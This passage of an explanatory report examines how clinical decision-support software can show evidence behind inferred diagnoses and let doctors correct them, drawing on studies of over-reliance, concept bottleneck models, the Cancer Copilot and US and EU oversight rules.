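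Confirmed conditions also need some detail, at least who confirmed them and when. A diagnosis a specialist confirmed after a scan deserves more trust than one a busy colleague accepted from the software's list last week. If the record labels both only as "confirmed", the next doctor cannot tell them apart.

### A display for the invented patient

Suppose the practice's software can now search letters from hospitals. For the patient with cirrhosis, its entry for heart failure might look like this:

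| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Status | Heart failure: inferred, not confirmed |
| Supports it | Furosemide, prescribed since March; raised natriuretic peptide in May |
| Counts against it | Liver clinic letter, April: "furosemide for ascites due to cirrhosis"; low total protein in the abdominal fluid |
| Other explanations for the peptide | Atrial fibrillation; chronic kidney disease |
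| Not found | Echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart); any clinician's diagnosis of heart failure |
| Not searched | Scanned letters from before 2023 |
| Depends on it | ACE inhibitor recommendation, on hold until a doctor confirms heart failure |

The letter in the third row gives another doctor's reason for the furosemide, which removes most of the case for heart failure. The atrial fibrillation and kidney disease in the fourth row make the peptide result less informative, but they do not count against the diagnosis, because many patients with heart failure have them too.

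Good software that took the letter into account might not have inferred heart failure, but a simple rule over structured data still would have. A designer could keep the rule and add a separate search for evidence against each condition it infers. This search can be simple because it only has to find passages for the doctor to read, not decide whether the inference is correct.

Missing evidence is harder to display well. According to Muret, Care Studio would flag a missing standard test, such as an HbA1c for a patient with diabetes. That flag mostly reminds the doctor to order the test. When a condition is inferred, a missing test can also be a reason to doubt it. Most patients with established heart failure have had an echocardiogram, so not finding one in the record counts slightly against the diagnosis. But this patient may have had one at a hospital whose records the practice cannot see,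 so the entry separates "not found" from "not searched".

Patients with several diseases nearly always have something in their records that counts weakly against each diagnosis. If the software lists all of this evidence, doctors will learn to skip that part of the screen or start to doubt correct diagnoses. A designer might therefore include contrary evidence only when it would noticeably lower the probability of the condition.

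### How to express uncertainty

A percentage is the obvious way to show how likely an inferred condition is, but the model's raw score needs correcting first, as Watson's did. AICare, a system that predicts patients' risks, uses temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant so that the resulting probabilities better match how often the predicted events occur.

The software can also report its past performance, for example "7 of the last 10 inferences like this one were right". That figure should come from chart review. If it comes from doctors' confirmations, every mistake they accepted will count as correct, and over-reliance will make the software look more accurate than it is.

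A doctor who reads "The furosemide may be for ascites" knows what to check, and she can confirm it or rule it out by opening a single letter. She would not know what to check from a figure of 70% alone, even a well-calibrated one. Color is a third way to signal confidence, and researchers have included it in a trial of methods for getting clinicians to scrutinize output.

### Studies of displays that clinicians can inspect

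AICare predicts risks rather than inferring diagnoses, but its display has many of the same parts. It estimates the risk of death within a year for patients on long-term dialysis, and the risk of preterm birth for women pregnant with more than one baby. It plots the patient's risk across visits, next to a list of the test results and other factors that contributed most to the estimate. Clicking on a factor adds its history to the plot. A language model also writes a short summary with advice.

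Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, tested AICare with 16 clinicians, including nurses and medical students, at three Chinese hospital sites. Each clinician assessed ten real, anonymized cases, five with AICare and five with a static summary of the same patient data. They deliberately included cases in which the model was wrong.

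Clinicians reported a lower mental workload with AICare (41.6 compared with 47.5 on a 100-point scale) and more confidence in their assessments (3.7 compared with 3.3 out of 5), but they were not measurably more accurate. The eight clinicians whose accuracy the team analyzed were right in 72.5% of assessments with AICare and 62.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.62). More confidence without a clear gain in accuracy is worrying in a tool meant to help people find mistakes. These figures also combine cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong, so they do not show how many of its errors the clinicians caught.

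Screen recordings showed that senior clinicians inspected the data more than junior ones did, hovering over points on the risk curve more than three times as often. The seniors' accuracy rose from 56% to 80% with AICare, while the juniors' fell from 73% to 60%. The display may have helped clinicians who used it to check and misled those who did not. But the accuracy results come from five seniors and three juniors, and neither change was statistically significant.

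In a clearer example of a caught error, one chief physician said in an interview that the language model's summary had flagged "digestive system disease" in a patient whose value for that factor was zero. She could see the contradiction because the display showed the value as well as the summary. Zhu and colleagues recommend linking each statement in a generated summary to the data behind it. They also recommend opening with only the overall trend and the three most important factors, since several clinicians found the full charts messy or overwhelming.

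Unlike evidence links, the importance percentages in AICare's factor list describe how much each factor contributed to the model's prediction. A doctor can see from them that the model relied heavily on albumin, but not whether it was right to do so. The clinicians also could not change a value to see how the predicted risk would change, though the team plans to add this feature.

*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* tested summaries for patients admitted to hospital with heart failure. The software first extracted relevant information from the patients' notes and then wrote the summary from those extracts, which makes it easier to trace a statement to its source. Physicians answered 88.0% of questions about the patients correctly with the summaries and 86.4% without them. Access to a summary did not make physicians significantly faster overall.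 Frequent users of the summaries finished sooner, but they may have been quicker readers anyway. The study compared having a summary with not having one, so it did not separately measure the benefit of being able to check a statement against its source.

In an earlier study, *Development and Validation of an Artificial Intelligence System to Optimize Clinician Review*, Chi, Chi and colleagues (2021) built software that sorted scanned referral records and extracted laboratory results into a table. The screen showed this output on the left, with links to the complete original on the right. Twelve gastroenterology clinicians each answered 22 questions about one record with the software and 22 about another without it. They took 10.5 minutes with the software and 12.8 without it. They answered 83.7% of the questions correctly with the software and 86.0% without it, a difference that was not significant.

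The software made many mistakes. It put only 74.3% of pages in the right category, and it scored 77.2% for extracting laboratory names with their values, on a measure that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. Clinicians who relied on it blindly would probably have answered more questions wrongly. Seeing the original pages beside the output may have protected clinicians from these mistakes, although Chi and colleagues did not test a version without the original pages.

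### Whether explanations help people catch errors

The most direct test with clinicians gave a discouraging result. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, JAMA, 2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge from written cases with chest X-rays whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or COPD. Some of the models that assisted them were deliberately biased, such as by diagnosing heart failure in anyone with a body mass index of 30 or more. For some clinicians, the software also highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

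Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without a model. Predictions from a normal model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with explanations. A biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with explanations, a difference that was not statistically significant. The explanations were image highlights, which show which part of an image the model used, but clinicians would have to work out for themselves that it was the wrong part. The study supports only the conclusion that image highlights did not reliably protect clinicians from biased models. It leaves open whether readable evidence from a record would do better.

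Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that some explanations may work when others fail because people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. If checking the explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task alone, they may just accept the answer. In experiments where online participants solved mazes with an AI's help, explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard and the explanation made a wrong answer much easier to spot. The experiments were not medical, but the reasoning applies well to the liver clinic letter, because reading one marked sentence takes a few seconds, while finding it among years of documents could take half the visit.

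In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 online workers judged factual claims with the help of an AI system. Everyone saw the system's verdict and its certainty, and could open the two documents behind them. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, while others saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, showing where the documents agreed or conflicted. Participants rated the documents as the most useful information whether the system was right or wrong. But they used the documents less often when they also had an explanation, and went back to them mainly when the explanation seemed inadequate.

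For clinical software, the danger is an explanation that is wrong but seems adequate. A doctor satisfied by a fluent paragraph about heart failure may never open the letter that contradicts it. Placing the evidence above the explanation, or leaving the explanation out, might reduce this risk. In early sessions of the same project, participants often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI. The team then added a time limit and changed the task from judging the claim to deciding whether to use the AI's prediction. Doctors already have limited time in a visit, and medical records are much longer than two short documents, so doctors may not share the workers' enthusiasm for evidence.

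### When a genuine citation fails to support the claim

Warren and colleagues cite a question-answering experiment in which participants clicked on at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time. They still over-relied less on answers with sources, perhaps because the experimenters had chosen correct sources. In a clinic, nobody has vetted the sources in advance, and a credible-looking link may reassure a doctor who does not open it.

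The first screen should show the words the inference depends on, with their date and author. A link should open the original at that exact passage, with enough surrounding text to reveal a negation or a heading such as "Family history". Few doctors will search a forty-page discharge file if the link only takes them to the top.

Even a precise link to a genuine entry can fail to support the inference. These examples are invented:

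- Three notes say "heart failure", but two are copies of the first, in which a doctor wrote it with a question mark.
- A billing code for heart failure supports the inference, but the doctor ordered the scan under that code to rule the condition out.
- A note says "heart failure", and the software cites it for "heart failure with reduced pumping function", which the note does not mention.
- A doctor accepted the software's inference last year, and the software now cites her entry as evidence.

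If software counts evidence that came from its own earlier inference, a mistake can look better supported every year. The software should trace each piece of evidence to its origin and exclude any that came from such an inference.

The furosemide prescription fails for another reason, as a calculation shows. The strength of evidence depends on how much more common it is in people with the condition than in similar people without it. Suppose 80% of patients with heart failure take furosemide, compared with 4% of other patients at the practice, a ratio of 20. If a patient's chance of heart failure was 10% before the doctor saw the prescription, the odds were 1 to 9. Multiplying by 20 gives 20 to 9, or a probability of about 69%.

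This patient should be compared with other people who have cirrhosis and ascites. If 80% of them take furosemide whether or not they have heart failure, the ratio is 1, and the probability of heart failure stays at 10%. The prescription and the link to it are the same in both calculations, but in the second the doctor knows about the ascites. An evidence link therefore works best beside the patient's other conditions, where the doctor can see what else might explain the entry.

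A developer can test whether the cited passages support an inferred condition by giving reviewers only those passages and asking whether they would reach the same conclusion. This test finds citations that are irrelevant or too weak, but not ones that were chosen selectively. A reviewer who sees only a furosemide prescription and a natriuretic peptide result might well infer heart failure too, so someone has to read the rest of the record to find any evidence against it.

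### What regulators expect clinicians to be able to check

In the United States, decision support for health professionals is not legally a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that the software must be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets this criterion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance dated January 29 that replaced a version from earlier that month.

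FDA recommends that the software or its labeling describe the intended patients, the required data, how the algorithm works and how well it performed in validation studies. It also recommends that the output give relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing, corrupted or unexpected data. In one of its examples, a tool that lists treatment options for kidney failure shows how the patient's information matches the criteria in a guideline and whether any expected information was missing from the record. FDA also warns against information overload and suggests putting the information most relevant to the decision first, with more detail available as appropriate.

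A list of inferred conditions with the evidence for and against each could fit this description well. But software must also meet the other criteria. If it interprets a scan or the raw trace of a heart rhythm, it fails the first criterion and remains a device, even if it meets the fourth by fully showing the basis for its output.

FDA also considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to fail the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for an independent review. The one-line instruction to treat spontaneous bacterial peritonitis immediately would probably fail for this reason. The 2022 guidance treated time pressure under the third criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that moving it to the fourth leaves FDA's overall approach unchanged, and that developers still do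 not know exactly when a decision counts as time-critical.

Separate American rules for certified health record systems are becoming weaker. An earlier rule required developers to supply "source attributes", facts about a decision support tool such as who developed and funded it. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), users had to be able to read them in plain language on the screen or through a link. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) lists known risks, training data and external validation among the additional attributes required for predictive tools.

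The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology published a final rule on October 28, 2026, that removes all of these requirements. According to The Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), the rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, and also ends risk-management duties for predictive tools. The American Hospital Association had asked the government to keep the decision support criteria, as TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports. Developers may still have obligations under customer contracts, FDA requirements or nondiscrimination laws, according to The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*.

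Source attributes describe a tool in general, so they could not have explained why the software inferred heart failure in a particular patient. But a doctor could have used them to check whether anyone had validated the software on patients with liver disease. Hospitals that want this information will now have to ask for it when they buy the software.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to make human oversight possible. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment moved the high-risk obligations to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical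 devices. Article 14 gives overseers a right to override the output but does not specify what the software must do afterward, so a dismiss button might satisfy it even if the software kept treating the patient as though she had heart failure.

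## Making a correction change the recommendation

When the invented patient's doctor rejects the diagnosis of heart failure, the recommendation to start an ACE inhibitor should disappear. Whether it does depends on how the software computes its advice. The most dependable design has two stages. The first, *g*, reads the record, *x*, and produces a list of intermediate conclusions, *c* = *g*(*x*). The second, *f*, reads only that list and produces the recommendation, *y* = *f*(*c*). When the doctor edits *c*, the software reruns *f* on the edited list to update *y*.

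Suppose the second stage has a single rule, which recommends an ACE inhibitor if the patient has heart failure, does not have ascites and is not already taking an ACE inhibitor. (A real rule would also check her blood pressure, potassium and kidney function.) The software has not read the liver clinic's letters, so its list initially includes heart failure but not ascites.

| Doctor's edit | Heart failure | Ascites | Takes an ACE inhibitor | Output |
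|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No | No | Start an ACE inhibitor |
| Rejects heart failure | No | No | No | Nothing |
| Adds ascites | Yes | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Makes both edits | No | Yes | No | Nothing |

Either edit stops today's recommendation. Adding ascites can also prevent a later recommendation for high blood pressure, only if that recommendation's rule checks for ascites.

The "no" under ascites is questionable because the software hasn't processed the letters and can't determine whether she has ascites. "Unknown" is more accurate, but the rule then needs a way to handle it. Treating "unknown" as "no" would recommend the drug to her, while treating it as "yes" would withhold the drug from everybody with a sparse record. A better rule would prompt the doctor to check for ascites before starting the drug.

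### Concept bottleneck models

A person can write *f* by hand, as in this example, or a computer can learn it from data. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named the learned version and studied what happens when somebody corrects it. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named, human-readable facts, called concepts, and then computes its output from those facts alone. Other researchers had built such models by 2009 to recognize faces and animals, but neural networks that predicted the answer directly from the image soon became more accurate.

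Koh and colleagues trained models to grade the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3. Their "bottleneck" models first predicted ten findings that radiologists use for this grade, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and then used them to predict the grade. The typical error was 0.42 to 0.44 points, about the same as the 0.44 of a standard network. When identifying 200 species of bird from photographs, the bottleneck models were wrong on 20% to 24% of the photographs, compared with 17.5% for the standard network.

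To simulate a radiologist's corrections, the team replaced the predicted facts with the values recorded in the dataset. Replacing just two of the ten reduced the typical error on the X-rays from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But the benefit varied between models in ways that their accuracy did not predict:

- One version learned *f* from the true facts, and another learned it from the facts that *g* had predicted. The version trained on true facts was slightly less accurate before any correction and more accurate once the team had corrected all ten.
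- In a version trained mainly to get the final grade right, inserting the true facts slightly increased the error.
- When the team replaced *f* with a simpler formula, the model was about as accurate as before, yet corrections helped it less. Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

They concluded that the accuracy of the facts and of the output is not enough to predict how well correction will work. A developer therefore has to test correction directly, by fixing wrong facts in a set of test records and measuring how the output changes. A rule written from a clinical guideline has an advantage because, like the version trained on true facts, it is built for true inputs, and a correction is supposed to make the inputs true.

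Later studies of medical images have also simulated the clinician. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) replaced wrong facts with true ones in models that diagnose cancer. These corrections raised AUC, a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, by 0.011 for masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules. The study describes the test as idealized because it assumes somebody already knows which facts are wrong.

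*NeRD* (2026), a study of skin lesions, corrected only cases in which the model got both the diagnosis and at least one fact wrong. Accuracy rose from 80.8% to 85.8% after an average of 2.3 corrections per case in 73 cases. Accuracy could not have fallen, because every corrected case was already misdiagnosed. A doctor may also edit cases that the software diagnosed correctly, so accuracy could fall in practice.

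### A second path around the edit

Koh and colleagues describe models that predict the facts and the output side by side from the same input, so editing the facts doesn't change the output. A partial bypass, in which the second stage receives both the facts and some of the original record, is harder to notice. The second stage can then infer the rejected fact again from the record. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) expresses this as *f*(*c*, *ψ*(*x*)), where *c* is the facts and *ψ*(*x*) is whatever the model has kept from the input. Developers have good reason to add such a path, since a list of named facts rarely contains everything that matters for the output.

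Software built on a language model can easily bypass a doctor's correction. If a developer asks the model for advice and gives it both the doctor's edited list and the full record, the model may recommend an ACE inhibitor again, because the furosemide and the raised peptide are still in the record. Telling the model to trust the doctor's list might reduce the problem, but the developer can rule it out only by producing the recommendation in a second stage that never receives the record.

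The facts themselves can also carry extra information, because many models pass the second stage a score rather than a yes or no. A heart failure score of 0.71 rather than 0.93 may partly reflect something else, such as how often the patient has been in the hospital, and the second stage can learn to use this. Researchers call this leakage. When the doctor sets the score to 0 or 1, the extra information is lost. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, note that a true correction can therefore make such a model less accurate.

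Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) showed in *Measuring What Matters* how large this effect can be. They generated pictures of two types of fictional robots that differ in body parts such as the shape of the feet, so they knew the exact rule for telling the types apart. In one experiment, the model was trained on data in which an AI system had labeled the facts. It classified 71.9% of robots correctly before any correction and 53.6%, close to chance, after the team had corrected every fact.

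To find the cause, the team replaced each of the model's scores with the model's own yes-or-no answer. This changed none of the facts, yet accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the model must have relied on extra information in the scores. Developers can run this test without a clinician. Rules that accept only "yes", "no" and "unknown" avoid the problem because they don't use scores.

### Linked facts and facts of the wrong size

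Medical facts depend on each other, so editing one can leave others inconsistent with it. If the doctor rejects heart failure, the list may still contain "heart failure with reduced pumping function" and "fluid overload due to heart failure", and any rule that reads those entries will keep producing advice based on them. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists the assumption that facts are independent as one of the five main limitations of these models.

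Koh and colleagues grouped the facts about each part of a bird, so that one answer about wing color set all the wing-color entries. Clinical software can do the same when facts are linked by definition. For example, a patient without heart failure cannot have a subtype of it. When the link is only probable, the software should ask the clinician before changing the related entry. Cirrhosis makes ascites more likely, but software that added ascites automatically would be making a new inference that nobody had checked.

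An edit also fails if the list has no entry for what the doctor knows. Suppose a patient should avoid ACE inhibitors because of ascites, but the list offers only "liver disease". If the rule withholds ACE inhibitors from anyone with liver disease, the doctor can protect this patient by adding it, but the same rule will deny the drug to people with mild fatty liver. If the rule doesn't take liver disease into account, adding it won't change the recommendation.

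The robots illustrate the opposite mistake, a list that is too detailed. The true rule depended on whether a robot's feet were pointed or flat, but one version of the list named the six kinds of foot in the training data. In the test, 40% of robots had a kind of foot not on the list. After the team corrected every fact, the model was correct for 92% of the robots with listed feet and 77% of the others. With the simpler entry, "pointed or flat", the figures were 93% and 91%. Skirzyński and colleagues also tried three more elaborate models that could use the image as well as the list. Even with every listed fact corrected, none was more accurate than a standard network with no list.

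### When fixing one error makes the output worse

A doctor's correct edit can make the recommendation worse, even when the software applies it correctly, if it removes one of two errors that had canceled each other out. Suppose the software has wrongly inferred that the invented patient has heart failure and, from an old prescription, that she still takes an ACE inhibitor. The rule recommends nothing, because it never recommends a drug the patient already takes. When her doctor corrects the second error, the software recommends starting an ACE inhibitor for heart failure she does not have.

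Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, study this problem in models that learn *f* from data. They point out that a model may have hundreds of facts and few users will check them all, so correction is usually partial. In their experiments, partial correction tended to do more harm when the list omitted more of the facts that mattered. Training a model to perform well once every fact is corrected did not reliably prevent harm when only some were corrected. They therefore penalized the model during training whenever correcting one more fact made its prediction worse. This greatly reduced the harm, and they report that it preserved accuracy.

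Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, dispute what such a reduction means. They separate the effect of corrections on the model's error into harm, *H*, the increase from corrections that raise the error, and gain, *G*, the decrease from those that lower it. Both are averaged over all corrections, so the error after correction equals the error before it plus *H* minus *G*. A model that ignores every correction has an *H* of zero, but its *G* is also zero.

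Lai and colleagues tested this on breast ultrasound, where experts had described features such as the margin of each lump. They compared a training method designed to limit the worst results of a correction with one that aimed for the best average result. In all 21 comparisons, the first method reduced the harm from corrections but reduced the benefit by more. They also tried the penalty from Verghese and colleagues on bird photographs, with 80 different sets of facts. It reduced harm in all 80 but also made the predictions less accurate, and almost all of the lost accuracy was present before any correction. A correction can do less harm when the model is already less accurate, so a developer who wants to know whether software is safe to correct should measure the error before and after correction as well as the harm.

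All these experiments assumed that the corrections were true, but reviewers also make mistakes. Skirzyński and colleagues compared a simulated expert, who was right about each fact 80% of the time, with a language model that was right about equally often overall. The expert's corrections achieved 42% of the improvement that perfect ones would have, and the language model's only 11%. Most of the language model's mistakes were about whether a robot had knees, the fact that needed correction most often. In a clinic, a reviewer's average accuracy could be similarly misleading if she makes most of her mistakes on the conditions that the software also gets wrong.

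### The Cancer Copilot

The company Color Health built a two-stage system for patients who have just learned that they have cancer. These patients need scans, blood tests and genetic tests before treatment can start, and many find out at their first visit to an oncologist that they must wait weeks for the results. The Cancer Copilot is supposed to help other doctors order the tests earlier. Al-Dajani, Duchicela and colleagues (2025), in *Expertise Is What We Want*, explain how it works:

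1. Before the system sees any patient, a language model reads a treatment guideline and extracts the possible tests, the questions that determine who needs them, and a logical rule for each test. Experts review the result.
2. For each patient, a language model answers the questions from the record with "yes", "no" or "unknown". It adds an explanation and cites the sentences it used.
3. A clinician reviews the answers and can change any of them.
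4. Conventional software applies the rules to the answers, so the same answers always lead to the same tests. It lists each relevant test as complete or missing, and a language model explains why the patient needs it.
5. The clinician reviews this list too, and can add, change or remove tests.

Skirzyński and colleagues count a system as a concept bottleneck model if a language model answers fixed questions and a rule turns the answers into a decision. The Copilot fits that description, and its rules accept only three answers, which leaves little room for leakage. A hospital can give its own rules priority over the national guideline, and experts can change one rule without retraining a model.

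The study used past records of 100 patients from the University of California, San Francisco, half with breast cancer and half with colon cancer. The system processed each patient's records twice, first up to the diagnosis and then up to the start of treatment. A primary care physician who worked for Color reviewed all 200 results.

| | Answers about the patient | Recommended tests |
|---|---|---|
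| Displayed | 12,532 | 2,971 |
| Changed by the physician | 260 (2.1%) | 135 (4.5%) |
| Valid corrections | 1.3% | 4.2% |
| Changes due to how the team had prepared the records | 0.7% | none reported |
| Physician's own mistakes | 0.1% | 0.3% |

About 40% of the valid corrections to answers fixed faulty inferences. For example, the system answered that a woman was past menopause because she was over 50, and the physician changed this to "unknown". Another 37% fixed date errors, such as describing a patient who was 56 at diagnosis as older than 65. The remaining 23% came from ambiguous questions. One asked whether breast cancer was "advanced disease (stage III)", which left it unclear how to answer for stage IV.

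Nearly half of the corrections to tests also concerned dates, and some of these changed only the explanation. In one case, the physician changed a patient's age from 62 to 55, but she needed the genetic test either way because the rule applied to anyone under 65. Another 39% reflected clinical judgment. For example, the system had recommended a PET-CT, a whole-body scan, because kidney failure and an enlarged heart suggested that the cancer had affected other organs. The physician removed the scan because neither problem came from the cancer.

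This mistake closely resembles the one about the invented patient's furosemide, since in both cases the findings were real but the software misread their cause. But the physician fixed this one by removing the test at the end. Unless someone also corrects the answer about organ involvement, any other rule that uses that answer will still treat the cancer as having spread. A two-stage design lets clinicians correct the premise, but it does not ensure that they will.

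### Three and a half seconds per answer

Al-Dajani and colleagues report that the physician took a median of 5.2 minutes to approve the answers for a breast cancer patient. The system displayed 8,932 answers in 100 breast cancer reviews, or about 89 per review, which works out to about 3.5 seconds per answer. The pace was similar for colon cancer, with 36 answers in 2.3 minutes, or 3.8 seconds each. The physician spent longer on each recommended test, about 8 to 9 seconds.

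A physician can read a question, its answer and perhaps part of the explanation in 3.5 seconds, but can't also open the record and read the cited sentences in context. That time is an average, though, and the physician may have sensibly spent longer on the harder answers. If she took two seconds for each of 80 obvious answers, such as whether the patient was pregnant, the other nine could have had about 17 seconds each. Even that is a short time to check whether a scan was suspicious or merely inconclusive.

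The report's headings label the other 97.9% of answers "not adjusted", but its abstract describes the system's accuracy as above 95%. An unadjusted answer isn't necessarily correct, because the physician may have missed an error. The 1.3% of answers with valid corrections equals the error rate only if the physician caught every error. If the physician had caught only half, the true rate would be 2.6%. Nobody established the right answers independently. The only reviewer worked for the company that makes the product and saw the system's answer before forming an opinion. The company's team also decided afterward which changes were valid.

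The study had no comparison group of clinicians working without the Copilot, so it can't support Color's stronger claims. When Color introduced the Copilot in June 2024, HIT Consultant (2024) reported initial findings that clinicians who used it were four times as likely to identify missing tests as those who did not. The article doesn't explain how Color obtained that figure.

The models are also old, all released in 2023 or 2024. According to OpenAI, the Copilot was built around GPT-4o, and Al-Dajani and colleagues used models from GPT-4 Turbo to o1 to translate guidelines into rules. Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, and Color planned to move date calculations into conventional code. Reviewing 89 answers would still be difficult, and valid corrections already averaged less than one per review.

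Because the second stage consists of rules, software can identify which answers deserve more attention by changing each one in turn, rerunning the rules and checking whether the recommendations change. For the invented patient, changing heart failure or ascites would alter the advice about ACE inhibitors, while changing atrial fibrillation would not, so the screen could list heart failure and ascites first. This method misses an error when another error hides its effect. If the software wrongly infers that she already takes an ACE inhibitor, changing heart failure doesn't alter that advice, so an incorrect heart failure diagnosis would move down the list.

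### Experiments with people who could edit

Unlike the Copilot study, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) compares an editable list with alternatives. It reports two studies with participants recruited online. In one, 363 participants judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 decided which of two sparrow species appeared in a photograph.

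Each participant judged ten items under one of four randomly assigned conditions: no support, the model's answer alone, the answer with the six facts behind it, or the answer with six facts they could edit. Editing a fact updated the model's answer. The email facts included "time pressure" and "reply request", and the sparrow facts included "striped chest" and "white throat". The model was wrong about two of the ten items, and participants were not told whether they were right.

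| Support | Emails: correct | Sparrows: correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and visible facts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable facts | 83% | 83% |

In the email study, people did better with any of the three kinds of support than with none, and the three did not differ significantly. In the sparrow study, people did significantly better than those without support only when they could see the facts, whether or not they could edit them. Editable facts had no measurable advantage over view-only facts in either study.

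The cases where the model was wrong matter most for safety. On those emails, participants who could see the facts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer. This substantial gain came from seeing the facts without being able to change them. The sparrow study found no significant difference between the groups on the items the model got wrong.

Participants made an average of 6.9 edits to the 60 email facts they saw, and 9.6 to the 60 sparrow facts. They changed wrong facts more often than right ones, at 22% versus 9% in the email study and 33% versus 5% in the sparrow study. Still, they left about four-fifths of the wrong email facts and two-thirds of the wrong sparrow facts unchanged. Part of the reason is that 36% of participants in the email study and 35% in the sparrow study never edited anything. But even the sparrow participants who made edits left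 roughly half of the wrong facts unchanged.

Editing an email fact did not help participants classify the email. They were right in 82% of cases where they made an edit and 83% where they did not. For sparrows, the figures were 88% and 79%. When the team excluded people who never edited, accuracy with editable sparrow facts rose to 86%, compared with 79% with the answer alone, a barely significant difference (p = 0.049).

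Bogani and colleagues conclude that editable facts help when people find the task hard, when the facts are objective and easy to identify, and when people use the controls. All three conditions are plausible, but the evidence for them is thin. The two studies differed in difficulty and in the clarity of their facts, so we can't tell which of these mattered. People who chose to edit may also have been more careful to begin with. The team replies that excluding people who didn't edit made no difference in the email study, which weakens this explanation somewhat but doesn't rule it out.

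### Dermatologists and Blackjack players

As part of an earlier pair of studies, *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten photographs each. Each photograph showed either melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth. A concept bottleneck model gave its own diagnosis and values for 22 skin features, such as "plaque" and "scale", which the doctors could adjust with sliders. The model was right about 70% of the photographs.

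Seven of the 12 doctors used the sliders, making 93 edits. The edits mostly made the facts more accurate or left them about the same, but they did not improve the model's diagnosis, and only 14 changed it. Furby and colleagues infer that the model gave weight to different facts than the doctors did. There was no meaningful difference in accuracy between the doctors who made edits, who diagnosed 78.6% of photographs correctly, and those who did not, who diagnosed 78.0% correctly.

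The groups did differ in how often they agreed with the model. Doctors who never edited gave the same diagnosis as the model 82% of the time, even though the model was right only 70% of the time. In cases where doctors made edits, they agreed with the model's initial answer 66% of the time. Editing may have made them more skeptical, or they may have edited because they already disagreed.

In the second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack with advice from a model. Of the 52 who could edit its facts, 23 did. Among those with a less accurate model and no other explanation, players who edited chose the best move 84% of the time, compared with 76% for players who could edit but didn't. Across the whole study, though, editing brought no statistically significant improvement. Bogani and colleagues criticize the small groups of 13 and the sliders, which let people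 set a yes-or-no fact to a value such as 0.4. They also point out that every dermatologist could edit, so the dermatology study can't separate the effect of editing from that of having the model's help.

### How far the results apply in a clinic

Clinicians will probably be reluctant to edit too, because the same reluctance appeared in every group. About a third of Bogani's participants, more than half of the Blackjack players and five of the 12 doctors never changed a fact. A hospital that installs an editable list should expect many users never to edit it.

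The accuracy figures are much less transferable. A volunteer had only six facts to consider, and could check "striped chest" by looking at the photograph beside it. The Copilot displayed about 89 facts for a breast cancer patient, and the evidence for each was somewhere in a long record. Clinicians should therefore be less likely to catch errors than the volunteers were, unless the display shows them the relevant sentence. Doctors have more at stake than the £5 bonus that Bogani's team offered its most accurate participants, but they also have less time.

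In all of these experiments, the volunteers and the model worked from the same photograph, email or cards, so an edit could only correct the model's reading of shared evidence. A doctor may know something that is not in the record, such as why a patient takes furosemide or that she stopped taking a drug last month. Corrections based on this knowledge could be far more useful than the volunteers' corrections, but none of the experiments measured them.

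The dermatologists were also working with a second stage that the model had learned from data, so they could not tell which edits would matter. With a written rule, the software can show the doctor that the ACE inhibitor recommendation depends on heart failure and ascites before she edits either one. She still has to judge whether the patient has heart failure, which is closer to deciding whether an email conveys "time pressure" than to checking whether a sparrow has a striped chest. A designer can make this easier by breaking the diagnosis into questions that the record can answer definitively, such as who prescribed the furosemide and for what, and whether the patient has had an echocardiogram.

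## Designing the correction controls and the record they leave

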